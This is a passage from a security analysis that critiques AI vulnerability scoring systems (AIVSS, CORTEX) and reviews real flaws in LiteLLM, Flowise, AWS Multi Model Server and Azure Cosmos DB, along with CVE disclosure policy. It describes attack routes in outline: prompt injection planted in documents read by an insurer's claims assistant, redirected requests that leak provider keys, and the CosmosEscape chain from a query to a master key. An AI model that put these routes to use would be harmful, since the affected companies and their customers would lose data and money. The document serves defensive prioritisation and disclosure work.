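| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9, medium | 7.5 | 9.2, critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3, critical | 6.5 | 9.7, critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3, medium | 6.5 | 8.3, high |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1, low | 6.5 | 7.1, high |

CVSS rates three of the ten problems critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and the other three high. An organisation with these problems would have learned more about which to fix first from the CVSS scores, because they fall into four ratings and the AIVSS scores fall into two.

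OWASP argues that the uplift can significantly reorder findings, so assessors should work from the AIVSS ranking. The formula can do this only if the flaws have different factor sums or threat multipliers; otherwise the flaw with the higher CVSS score stays ahead. Even with different factor sums, only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places in the table, and both end up critical, 0.1 apart.

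The default multiplier explains much of the crowding. If an assessor treated all ten examples as theoretical and used 0.50, four would be rated critical, four high and two medium. That spread is more useful, but assessors who follow the default won't get it.

The identity example, in which an attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, has a different problem. Its factor scores describe the attacker's deepfake agent instead of a system that the victim runs. The victim's company cannot reduce the autonomy of the attacker's software, so it cannot act on the score.

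### Ordinal scores and arithmetic

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws but do not measure the distances between them. Assessors should not average the scores, and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. A difference that crosses a severity boundary, such as that between 6.8 and 7.2, still matters.

This is good advice for reading the scores, but OWASP does not follow it in the formula. The formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, as if the distance between them were a real quantity. It also adds up ten rough judgements, as if an agent with partial logs and one session of memory were exactly as dangerous as one that acts alone in a live system. If decimals within a rating mean nothing, as the advice implies, the seven critical examples are tied, while scores of 8.9 and 9.0 still get different ratings.

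Scores calculated from categories can still match expert judgement, as Mell and colleagues found for the CVSS 3.1 equation. The AIVSS formula would be much easier to accept if someone had tested it the same way.

OWASP is also working with industry and academic partners on a version of SSVC, the decision-tree method, for AI agents, and has opened a draft for contributions. A tree could branch directly on whether an agent acts without approval and what it can reach, without converting these factors into decimals. OWASP intends people to use the tree together with the AIVSS ratings. If those ratings put most flaws in a capable agent at high or critical, people will have to rely mostly on the tree to prioritize them.

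### Constraining the agent instead of patching the flaw

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. They can give it less autonomy, fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human oversight. In OWASP's example, shown in the last row of the table, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the uplift is 5.0.

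Following this advice lowers the AIVSS score. If the assistant could not change its own goals, remembered only one session and used narrower context, its factor sum would fall from 6.5 to 4.5 and its AIVSS score from 7.1 to 5.5. Reducing the CVSS score from 2.1 to 1.0 would lower the AIVSS score only to 6.7. Limiting the agent's capabilities first is right for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. It would be wrong for an ordinary bug, because a patch that removes the bug leaves no vulnerability to score.

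However, the example's CVSS score is probably too low. OWASP marks user interaction as Active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but this metric is about people other than the attacker, as OWASP's earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, correctly stated. If nobody else has to act, the CVSS score rises and the uplift shrinks.

The advice works less well on a flaw with a high CVSS score, which leaves little gap for the factors to act on. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol for AI agents, gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.3 to an attack that poisons an agent's context before a payment is signed. The same vector suits the hidden line in the repairer's quote to the insurer's claims assistant, because the attacker needs no account, the customer takes part without meaning to, and the damage is a wrong decision by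 the assistant and a wrong payment in another system.

Suppose the assistant gets 1 for autonomy, language and non-determinism and 0.5 for tools, context, opacity and persistence. The factor sum is 5.0 and the score is 9.1, which is rated critical. The insurer then requires an employee to approve every payment. An assessor could record this change in either of two places.

- If the assessor changes autonomy from 1 to 0, the score falls to 9.0.
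- If the assessor counts the approval as strong mitigation, the score falls to 6.1.

The same safeguard changes the score by 0.1 points in one place and 3 points in the other. An assessor could also record it in the CVSS vector, since another person now has to act. Two careful assessors could therefore describe the same assistant accurately but disagree about whether its flaw is critical or medium. This matters more because OWASP suggests using the scores when deciding whether to release an agent.

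### The earlier formulas

The earlier draft multiplied nine AI metrics together, including the model's robustness, the sensitivity of its data and the importance of its decisions. Each ran from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more danger, and a further multiplier of up to 1.5 allowed for complex models. Multiplying fractions produces smaller numbers, so before the final multiplier a system with 0.5 on all nine metrics would get 0.002, and one with 0.9 on all nine would get only 0.39. A single 0 would make the whole product 0, so a model with perfect robustness would get 0 however poor its data protection was. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, a copy of the project's code, shows that this part had a weight of 0.45 in the total, the largest of the three.

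In version 0.5, OWASP replaced this with an average.

```
AIVSS 0.5 = ((CVSS + factor sum) / 2) × 0.97
```

This is simple and spreads the scores out much better. Of the same ten risks, four were high, five medium and one low, and none was critical. But it could score a severe flaw far too low. The malicious library, with a CVSS score of 9.3 and a factor sum of 1.0, scored only 5.0, or medium, although a complete takeover of the host is severe even when the software on it has little autonomy. The uplift in version 0.8 corrects this, since without mitigation the result can't fall below the CVSS score, but it also causes the crowding at the top.

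The old formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026, five months after version 0.8, averages the two scores as in version 0.5 and applies a separate mitigation factor. In one calculation, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 gets an AIVSS score of 6.3 (medium), which implies a factor sum of 4.0. Version 0.8 gives 9.3 (critical) for the same inputs. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version.

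### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system that covers biased decisions, misinformation and surveillance as well as attacks. It sorts more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 groups. Each group gets a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database, and an impact (I) from 1 to 5. With the default settings, the calculation is as follows:

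```
U     = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)
Score = 0.35 U + 0.15 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 T + 0.10 E + 0.15 R
```

The other five letters describe the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of regulation and oversight, T the technical exposure, E the exposure to the public, and R the risk that remains after safeguards. A score of 0.85 or more is critical, and 0.70 to 0.84 is high.

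In CORTEX, prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909. In a general-purpose chatbot, the five system values contribute 0.4375 and the total is 0.756, which is high. With the default values that Muhammad and colleagues suggest for other systems, the same attack scores 0.88 in a medical diagnostic assistant, which is critical, and 0.68 in an internal research sandbox, which is moderate. AIVSS has no factor for the sensitivity of the setting, so CORTEX is better in this respect.

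But CORTEX has the same problem with floors. It gives every failure the chatbot's 0.4375, including those in two groups with a likelihood of zero. No failure can score more than 0.77, so no failure in a general-purpose chatbot can be critical. Six of the 29 groups tie at 0.756.

The curve also flattens as L × I grows, although Muhammad and colleagues want the score to rise disproportionately for failures that are both likely and harmful. U rises by 0.45 when L × I goes from 0 to 5, but by only 0.04 when it goes from 20 to 25. The values for G are odd too, because a company with externally audited AI management gets a higher number, and therefore a higher risk score, than one with less mature controls.

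The likelihood figures are based on incidents that reached a public database. A biased hiring tool may make the news, but a company whose agent leaked its files has good reason not to report it, so the ranking is a weak guide to attacks. CORTEX also scores whole categories of failure, so an organisation can't use it to decide which of two prompt injection flaws is worse.

### Whether anyone has tested the scores

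Different people using a scoring system should give the same flaw roughly the same score, and the flaws with high scores should turn out to be the ones that cause harm. Nobody appears to have published a test of either requirement for AIVSS or CORTEX.

Muhammad and colleagues ran simulations that varied the inputs at random 1,000 times for each of ten groups. The standard deviations were small, between 0.011 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers chose how much the inputs could vary, for instance by up to 10% either way for likelihood and impact. The simulations therefore show how small errors affect the score, but not whether real assessors make only small errors.

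OWASP offers a December 2025 survey of its contributors as an outside check on AIVSS. The contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe of the ten risks, followed closely by interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. They ranked untraceability and cascading failures lowest. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation scores lowest and cascading failures score 9.4. If risks in the same survey group are treated as tied, the rank correlation between the survey and the example scores is about zero. The survey therefore doesn't support the formula, but it isn't a fair test of it either, because contributors ranked whole categories while each example scores a single scenario, and the goal manipulation scenario is deliberately mild.

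OWASP also reports that the average rankings spanned only 31% of the possible range, and takes this as a sign that the ten risks are closely linked. Disagreement among the contributors would produce the same result. If half of them put a risk first and the other half put it last, its average would land in the middle.

The best evidence on AIVSS's consistency is how OWASP's own scores changed between versions 0.5 and 0.8. Nine of the ten factors are the same and the scenarios are nearly identical, yet all ten factor sums rose, by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. The sum for the malicious library rose from 1.0 to 6.5. OWASP first treated the library as an ordinary software flaw and the agent as merely its victim, but in version 0.8 it gives full points for what the attacker inherits afterwards, such as the agent's identity and its links to other agents. Both readings are defensible, which suggests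 that the rubric leaves too much open. If OWASP's own scores can differ by 5.5 points out of 10, an insurer's security team and its outside auditor will probably also reach different scores.

It would be easy to test whether assessors agree. Ten of them could score the same five agents separately and compare their ratings. Until someone does this, the ten questions are more useful than the score they produce. Testing whether the scores predict attacks would take longer, because it needs a large set of agent flaws scored before anyone knew whether attackers would use them.

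## LiteLLM, Flowise and AWS Multi Model Server: ordinary flaws in AI software

AIVSS raises a flaw's score according to what an agent can do, but much of the software around a model fails for reasons unrelated to agents. For example, a developer forgets a permission check, or a server sends a password to an unverified address. Moneycab's *TrendAI*, an article on a report by the security company of that name, attributes most AI security incidents in the first half of 2026 to access without a login, unpatched software and poorly kept secrets, and few to attacks on models.

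Four ordinary software flaws, two in the AI gateway LiteLLM, one in the agent builder Flowise and one in AWS's Multi Model Server, have CVSS scores between 5.3 and 10.0. These scores are a poor guide to which flaw a company should fix first, because they leave out most of what each program holds and who can reach it.

### What each program holds

Developers and applications that use an AI gateway get a key that works only there. When a request arrives, the gateway attaches the provider's real key and forwards the request. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an attacker who takes over the gateway's machine finds the master key (in effect the administrator's password), the login to the gateway's database, the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and every other provider, and the credentials of connected agents and tools. The gateway encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the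 key that decrypts them is on the same machine.

In 2026 gateways also began to host tools for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Voice&Data reports that in some deployments the tools ran under the same cloud identity as the gateway. In those deployments, an intruder in the gateway gets the company's cloud permissions as well as its model accounts.

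An agent builder such as Flowise is a website where users assemble an agent by connecting boxes that represent components such as a model, a prompt, a database or a mailbox. Flowise stores a credential for each connection. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Flowise installation that the security company Intruder found while looking for AI services open to the internet. The installation showed visitors the complete logic of a business's chatbot and a list of its credentials. Flowise hid the stored values, but visitors could still use the connected tools. An attacker could therefore get customer records without seeing the database password if the agent builder ran the query.

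A model server usually holds fewer secrets. It has the model, the prompts and replies that pass through it, and access to whatever its machine's service identity can reach. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) lists the likely consequences of a compromise: theft of the model, code running elsewhere in the cluster, and cryptocurrency miners on the GPUs. If anybody can download the model, the owner loses nothing by its theft, and the main concern is what the service identity can reach.

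### LiteLLM's missing permission check

The security company Check Point published an analysis of two LiteLLM flaws on 13 October 2026. The flaws were already six months old, though much of the press treated them as new. According to Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA*, LiteLLM fixed the first in version 1.83.0 and the second in version 1.83.9, released on 17 April.

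The first, CVE-2026-35029, is a missing permission check. Only administrators are meant to change the gateway's settings. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explained in *Security Update* that the function for changing them confirmed that the caller had a valid key but not that the caller was an administrator. The settings control which files the server reads, which code it loads and what the administrator's password is, so anyone who could change them could read secrets, run programs on the machine or lock the real administrator out.

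Several people found the flaw independently. Müller writes in *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* that he reported it on 26 February, heard back on 10 March after a reminder, and saw a fix on 1 April. He had confirmed the flaw in version 1.81.12, then the latest. The security company Zenity found that the earlier version 1.81.0 refused the change, perhaps because Zenity tested a different kind of account. Owners should follow the CVE record, which lists every version before 1.83.0 as vulnerable.

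OSV's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026) gives the CVSS 4.0 vector behind the score of 8.7. The attacker works over the network, needs an ordinary account and gains full control of the gateway. The vector rates the damage to subsequent systems as only Low, which is hard to accept for a program whose purpose is to hold the keys to other systems. Rating the loss of confidentiality and integrity there as High would make the flaw critical. Version 3.1 has no separate metric for subsequent systems, so the score would be 8.8 if the scorer kept the scope unchanged and 9.9 if they counted the provider accounts as lying across a security boundary.

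Dholakia and Jaffer correctly stress that nobody can exploit the flaw without a valid key, which justifies the small CVSS deduction. But a gateway exists to hand out keys, and at the insurer every developer and the claims assistant have one. A key left in a shared notebook would have been enough to exploit the flaw.

### The redirected request

The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. LiteLLM let users choose where their requests were sent, which is useful for a company that runs models in several places. But it did not check the address, and it still attached the company's provider key. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, any user of the gateway could send requests to their own server and read the key.

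The gateway decrypts the provider's key and sends it to the attacker, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the gateway, read its files or defeat its encryption. Requests to each provider carry that provider's key, so an attacker could presumably collect the keys one at a time by asking for a different provider's model each time.

TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the LiteLLM flaw's score as 5.3, which is medium severity. At least two other LiteLLM flaws of the same type have higher scores.

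| Redirected-request flaw in LiteLLM | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-6587 | September 2024 | 7.5 in CVSS 3, 8.7 in CVSS 4.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | April 2026 (fix), October 2026 (analysis) | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | September 2026 | 6.5 |

All three flaws send a provider's key to an attacker. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) gives the 2024 flaw a vector in which the attacker needs no account and the loss of confidentiality is High. In CVSS 4.0, a flaw that requires an ordinary account and causes a Low loss of confidentiality scores 5.3. Changing only the confidentiality rating to High raises the score to 7.1.

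A leaked provider key fits the CVSS definition of High confidentiality impact well. That definition includes the disclosure of a small amount of information with direct and serious consequences, such as an administrator's password, and Check Point notes that a provider key gives "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". The specification therefore doesn't support choosing Low just because only one line of text leaks and the rest of the gateway's data isn't exposed.

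I would rate the flaw high rather than medium, mainly because the gateway holds many keys and the owner may not notice the theft until an invoice arrives. There are some reasons to rate it medium. The company can cancel a stolen key in minutes, a spending limit at the provider caps the bill, and the key doesn't let the attacker into the insurer's claims files.

The advice accompanying the October coverage was to install version 1.83.9 or later, but it was already out of date. A new CVE for the third flaw in the table had appeared on 2 September. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes the flaw as incomplete validation that failed to remove the stored key when a user changed the destination. According to NixOS, the fixes are in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2. A company that installed 1.83.9 in October would have fixed one request-redirection flaw but remained exposed to another.

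### Counting exposed gateways

IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) reports that TrendAI found more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP enabled. TrendAI attributes this often-quoted figure to its own telemetry but does not explain how it identified gateways or whether it removed duplicates.

Other counts are far lower. The search service Criminal IP found just over 2,000 web pages with "LiteLLM" in the title in April 2026. A Wiz scan in February found 3,074, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Some of the difference is due to growth. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that the number of exposed LiteLLM installations rose 97% in the period that the scanning company Censys studied. But a doubling explains little of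 a sevenfold gap, so most of it probably comes from differences in how the installations were counted. A search by page title misses any gateway whose owner has changed or hidden the page.

A company with applications in several clouds may have a reason to make its gateway reachable from the internet, so Criminal IP goes too far in treating every gateway it found as misconfigured because gateways belong on private networks. Wiz's scan used a better test, which was whether a stranger could get in. Of its 3,074 gateways, 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key, and 191 of those required no login at all. Those owners have given every visitor administrator's rights. Patching doesn't help them, because a visitor with the master key can change the settings as a legitimate administrator would.

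All these counts also miss gateways that a company doesn't know it has. Check Point warns that LiteLLM comes bundled with other products for building AI applications, so it may be running where nobody chose to install it.

### How soon attackers arrive

Zenity runs decoy gateways that record attacks. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests to the gateways' administrative functions from 73 addresses between February and June 2026. The first attempts on the settings function came on 7 April, one day after CVE-2026-35029 was published.

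That one-day gap is Zenity's headline, but requests that used the known method for reading secret files arrived only between 5 and 12 May, a month after publication. Zenity also saw no one use a stolen low-privilege key, which is when the missing check matters. The attackers mostly sent no key or tried the defaults, so they were looking for the gateways that Wiz's scan had counted as open. They learned from the flaw which function to try, but their success depended on owners never having set a proper key.

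Other flaws in AI software show how widely the interval varies.

| Flaw | Disclosure | What is known about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 (SQL injection, no account needed) | April 2026 | Within 36 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 | 6 April 2026 | Probing after 1 day, file theft attempted after 29 days |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 (runs commands on the host) | April 2026 | In KEV from 8 June |
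| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | September 2025 | First seen in April 2026 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2024-6587 | September 2024 | Over 2,000 attempts from April to June 2026 |

The 36-hour figure comes from SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. Attackers could exploit that flaw without an account, and it affected the default set-up, so they had good reason to act quickly. The last row comes from Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*. Most of those attempts used a variant of the old flaw that the 2024 patch does not cover. All the intervals are upper limits, since a decoy records only the attacks that reach it.

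CVE-2026-42271 shows how a severity rating can become outdated when a second flaw removes the need for an account. LiteLLM offered a function for testing a connection to a new tool, which any user with a key could misuse to run commands on the host. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then combined this with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM depends on, which let anyone try the attack without a key. Whoever scored LiteLLM's flaw in April could not have known about the Starlette flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed whether the real attackers used this combination.

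The software's makers are worried about the short intervals. LiteLLM argues that a public patch now exposes the flaw to attackers immediately, because AI agents can work it out from the repair, and it has started a private registry for fixes to its most severe flaws. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't examine a private fix, which is a real loss for a product whose earlier repairs were incomplete.

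Old flaws are also a danger. TrendAI found that more than 70% of the exploits criminals request on underground markets target flaws over two years old. A company that patches within a day but overlooks one server still leaves the kind of old flaw many attackers are looking for.

### Flowise: a perfect ten that nobody attacked for months

CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Flowise let users enter settings for connecting an agent to an MCP server, and it ran part of that text as code without checking it. Anyone who could submit these settings could therefore run any code on the machine. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6, in September 2025.

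The first known attacks came the following April. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck saw them come from a single address on the satellite internet service Starlink, and counted more than 12,000 Flowise installations open to the internet. The flaw was the third in Flowise that attackers had used. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon pointed out that defenders had had more than six months to install the fix.

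SecurityWeek puts the count at 12,000 to 15,000 but adds that nobody knows how many of those run a vulnerable version, so the figure is less alarming than it first appears. After six months the share could be small, although TrendAI found that most of 12,461 exposed installations of another AI tool, Ollama, were badly out of date. One address is also weak evidence of a campaign.

A company that ranked its work by score would have been right to fix Flowise at once in September 2025, though attacks didn't begin for another seven months. A company that waited for evidence of attacks would have started in April 2026, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The six quiet months did the second company no harm, but it couldn't have known in advance that it would have that long, and LiteLLM's users had only 36 hours.

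### Multi Model Server: critical, with no fix to install

AWS wrote Multi Model Server as a general tool for deploying machine learning models. Its bulletin on the software, which TheNote reposts in Chinese, covers two flaws, CVE-2026-115812 and CVE-2026-115813. The first has a score of 9.8, the same as the flaw in the insurer's model server in the earlier example. Multi Model Server has reached end of life, and AWS does not plan a fix.

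Scoring systems handle unfixed flaws badly. The temporal score in CVSS 3.1 gets no reduction when there is no fix, so this flaw scores 9.8 both on the day of publication, when a team might expect a patch within the week, and a year later, when it is clear that none will come. Some vulnerability scanners also let users shorten reports by hiding flaws that have no fix, which would remove this one.

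The owner has to replace the software. Until then, the only protection is to restrict who can reach the server and what permissions its service identity has. Replacement can take months if an old fraud-detection model works only with an old version of its libraries and the team that built it has left. Some owners don't know they have the software. AWS's SageMaker Inference Toolkit, which customers can use to build containers for their own models, was built on Multi Model Server, so the software may be in a container that nobody has opened in years.

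### The same mistakes elsewhere

Two other AI frameworks had the same types of flaws. Chainlit, which developers use to build chat websites, let users read files from the server (CVE-2026-22218) and control where it sent requests (CVE-2026-22219). Dify, an agent builder like Flowise, also had a flaw of the second type (CVE-2025-56520).

Developers spread some of these mistakes by copying code. Researchers at Oligo Security traced a dangerous use of the Pickle format from Meta's Llama software to model servers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. In some files, a comment named the project the code came from. Meta's original flaw had two published severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. Meta fixed it in October 2024, but a year later one of the copies remained unpatched and another had only an incomplete fix. A company that uses one of these servers can't assume that a fix in the original project has reached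 it.

### Ranking the four flaws

| Flaw | Score | Attacks | Exposure | Fix | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | 10.0 | Seen from April 2026 | 12,000 to 15,000 public installations, versions unknown | September 2025 | Use of every connected tool |
| Multi Model Server, CVE-2026-115812 | 9.8 | None appear to have been reported | Unknown | None planned | The model, its prompts and the server's service identity |
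| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 | 8.7 | Attempts on decoys from April 2026 | 2,000 to 23,000 public gateways; needs a key | April 2026 | All provider keys and control of the gateway |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59823 | 5.3 | Many attempts with an older flaw of the same type | As above | April 2026 | Provider keys |

The scores aren't quite comparable because they use different versions of CVSS. LiteLLM's 8.7 is a version 4.0 score, and a flaw that scores 9.8 under version 3.1 because it gives full control without an account would score 9.3 under version 4.0. Under version 3.1 with a changed scope, CVE-2026-35029 would have scored 9.9, higher than Multi Model Server.

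Suppose the insurer runs all three products. Its Flowise is a test copy on an internal network, with invented data and no real credentials. Multi Model Server runs an old fraud model and accepts requests from one application, and its identity can read only the model file. The LiteLLM gateway serves two hundred employees and the claims assistant, and holds the keys to four model providers. Staff read CISA's warning about LiteLLM in June and installed version 1.83.7, which fixes the flaw listed in KEV and the missing permission check, but not the redirected-request flaw.

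I think the insurer should deal with the gateway first, then Multi Model Server, then Flowise, which is the reverse of their order by severity score. The gateway flaw is rated medium, at 5.3, but any of two hundred key holders, or anyone who has stolen one of their keys, can use it to take the provider keys, and the fix is a routine upgrade. Multi Model Server comes second because replacing it will take the longest and nothing will improve while the insurer waits. Flowise scores 10 but has nothing worth stealing, so its update can wait for the normal cycle, though it would be better to delete the test copy, which would take an hour.

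The ranking by score would be correct if the Flowise copy were open to the internet and one of its boxes held the login to the claims database. Flowise should then come first, ahead of everything in the gateway. The order depends mostly on who can send the program a request and which credentials it will use on their behalf, and the insurer can look up both in an afternoon. The number of exposed servers elsewhere matters much less, because it indicates how likely criminals are to write an attack but not whether the attack would succeed against the insurer.

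Upgrading also doesn't secure credentials that have already been stolen. If the gateway was open to strangers before the upgrade, Zenity advises its owner to assume the provider keys and the database login were stolen and replace them all, whatever the flaw's severity score.

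## Flaws in hosted services: who publishes them and who rates them

The insurer could rank the flaws in its gateway and model server because it could check each one's public record against its own copy. A flaw in a service the provider runs may have no such record. The provider repairs it on its own servers and customers have nothing to install, so the provider may see no reason to announce it. Without a CVE there is usually no official score and no EPSS estimate, and customers may hear of the flaw only if the people who found it publish their work.

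### CosmosEscape

Azure Cosmos DB is a Microsoft database service on which many customers share infrastructure. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how an attacker could start with one query and reach every database on the service.

1. Customers can query Cosmos DB in Gremlin, a language for data about connections, such as who knows whom. The service turned each query into program code and ran it under restrictions. These did not fully cover reflection, a feature that lets a running program find and call other code, so a customer's query could run commands on Microsoft's server.
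2. That server was a gateway that handled many customers' queries. It stored no customer databases, but it opened them with each account's primary key, which gives full read and write access.
3. The gateway fetched those keys with a signing key. Wiz found that the signing key worked for every account in every region, and named it the Cosmos Master Key.
4. The same key opened a directory of accounts that an attacker could search by organisation to pick a victim.

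Customers who had closed their databases to the public internet were exposed too, because the gateway was the component that enforced those network settings.

The flaw matters for AI because applications often keep chat histories, agent memories and retrieval documents in this kind of database. Microsoft's Copilot stores data in Cosmos DB. If the insurer kept its claims files there, an attacker could have read them all. With write access, the attacker could also have planted a prompt injection for the claims assistant to retrieve.

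Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft blocked the Gremlin route within 48 hours and finished replacing the underlying design in July 2026. In a statement published by Wiz, Microsoft said that extensive reviews of its access logs showed no unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' tests, and that customers did not need to do anything.

InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) reports that the flaw has no CVE, no CVSS score and no advisory from Microsoft's security response centre, although Microsoft published advisories for two earlier flaws in the same service.

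Wiz calls the flaw critical, and a rough calculation supports that. A flaw that lets an attacker with an ordinary account read and change other customers' data scores 9.6 under CVSS 3.1 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:N). The score would be the same if the attacker could reach only one other customer's database.

### What the customers cannot check

Neither Wiz nor Microsoft has stated when the vulnerable code went into service or what period the log review covered. If the flaw existed for three years and Microsoft has one year of logs, a finding of "no evidence" would cover only one of those years. A customer deciding whether to tell its own clients about a possible leak needs both pieces of information.

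The hotfix closed the route to the master key, but a copy stolen earlier might have kept working until Microsoft replaced the key. It is unclear from either account whether Microsoft did so before July 2026. Stolen copies of individual accounts' primary keys would also work until the account's owner changes them. Microsoft's advice that no action is required is reasonable if nobody stole anything, but a cautious customer could still replace its keys now that the master key is gone.

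Some customers got more information after ChaosDB, a 2021 flaw in the same service, Azure Cosmos DB. HotHardware's *Microsoft Azure Cosmos DB Database Security Flaw Exposed Client Data For Years* quotes Wiz's complaint that Microsoft emailed only the customers affected during about a week of research, although the flaw had been exploitable for at least months.

Practitioners quoted by InfoQ disagreed about whether Microsoft was slow in 2026. The gateway needed the master key for every request, so removing the key meant rebuilding how the whole service handles credentials. That is a good explanation for the eight months. It also justifies some secrecy during them, since an early announcement would have alerted attackers to the key, but it doesn't explain why there was still no CVE after the repair.

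### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE

The organisations that assign CVE identifiers are called numbering authorities, and many are companies that assign them for their own products. Until 2024 the rules discouraged these authorities from assigning CVEs to cloud flaws. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a rule added in 2019 allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or peers had to act to resolve it.

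The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. Under these rules, a numbering authority should disclose a flaw and assign a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. The authority must not refuse to do so only because the technology is cloud or AI, and it must tag the record "exclusively-hosted-service" if the product exists only as a hosted service.

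CosmosEscape plainly had the potential for significant harm. But "should" in these rules means recommended, so Microsoft broke no obligation by leaving it out.

The supplier also gets the first chance to assign a CVE. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another authority assign the CVE. This makes it harder for a reluctant supplier to block a CVE, but somebody has to ask, and the supplier can still argue its case.

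*Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued* describes a dispute from spring 2026, in which Microsoft rejected a report by the researcher Justin O'Leary. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures, validated the flaw on 16 April. On 4 May Microsoft staff reportedly recommended against a CVE, arguing that the attacker would already need administrator access. O'Leary says the attack grants that access instead of requiring it. This is largely his account, and without a public record outsiders have little to judge it by.

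For AI, the rules contain two provisions that matter more than their wording suggests.

- **Imperfect defences.** Getting past a detection technique that is inherently imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability. By that standard, an email that slips past Copilot's injection classifier gets no CVE, while the data theft that follows can. This is close to the line that Microsoft and Google already draw.
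- **Unsafe defaults.** Authorities should treat default settings with surprising or poorly documented security effects as vulnerabilities, but may exempt those that are consistently well documented and widely known. Google's default permissions for Vertex AI agents were a good candidate when researchers reported them. Google has since improved its documentation, which gives it a better argument for an exemption.

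The rules don't mention prompt injection by name. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, record that a working group had drafted a playbook on when prompt injection and unsafe model files should get CVEs, though no final version appears to have followed. The group held that most problems arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position. This position suits companies that make models, but it is also practical, because an application has versions and someone who can repair it. However, it leaves a weakness common to every application built on one model without a single entry.

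### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon publish

In June 2024 Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers do not need to take any action. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that providers used to stay silent in such cases because they assumed that customers with no update to install needed no information.

Microsoft has often kept that promise, and it has published less severe flaws too. A month after Wiz reported CosmosEscape, Microsoft published a different Cosmos DB flaw that let an attacker run a script in a victim's browser. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64675* (2025) shows that the attack required some action by the victim. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35435* (2026) covers a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and a list kept by STAR Labs gives that flaw a score of 10.

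| Flaw in a Microsoft hosted service | Public record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE, June 2025 | 9.3 |
| Script flaw in Cosmos DB, CVE-2025-64675 | CVE, December 2025 | 8.3 |
| Azure AI Foundry, CVE-2026-35435 | CVE, May 2026 | 10.0 |
| CosmosEscape | No CVE | None |

A company that counted Cosmos DB's published flaws would find the one that required action by a victim but miss the one that gave access to every database. Microsoft did not explain the omission in its statement.

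According to the Atlantic Council, Google made a similar promise in 2024, also limited to critical flaws. Google assigned a CVE to the Vertex AI Workbench flaw that let an attacker take over another tenant's account.

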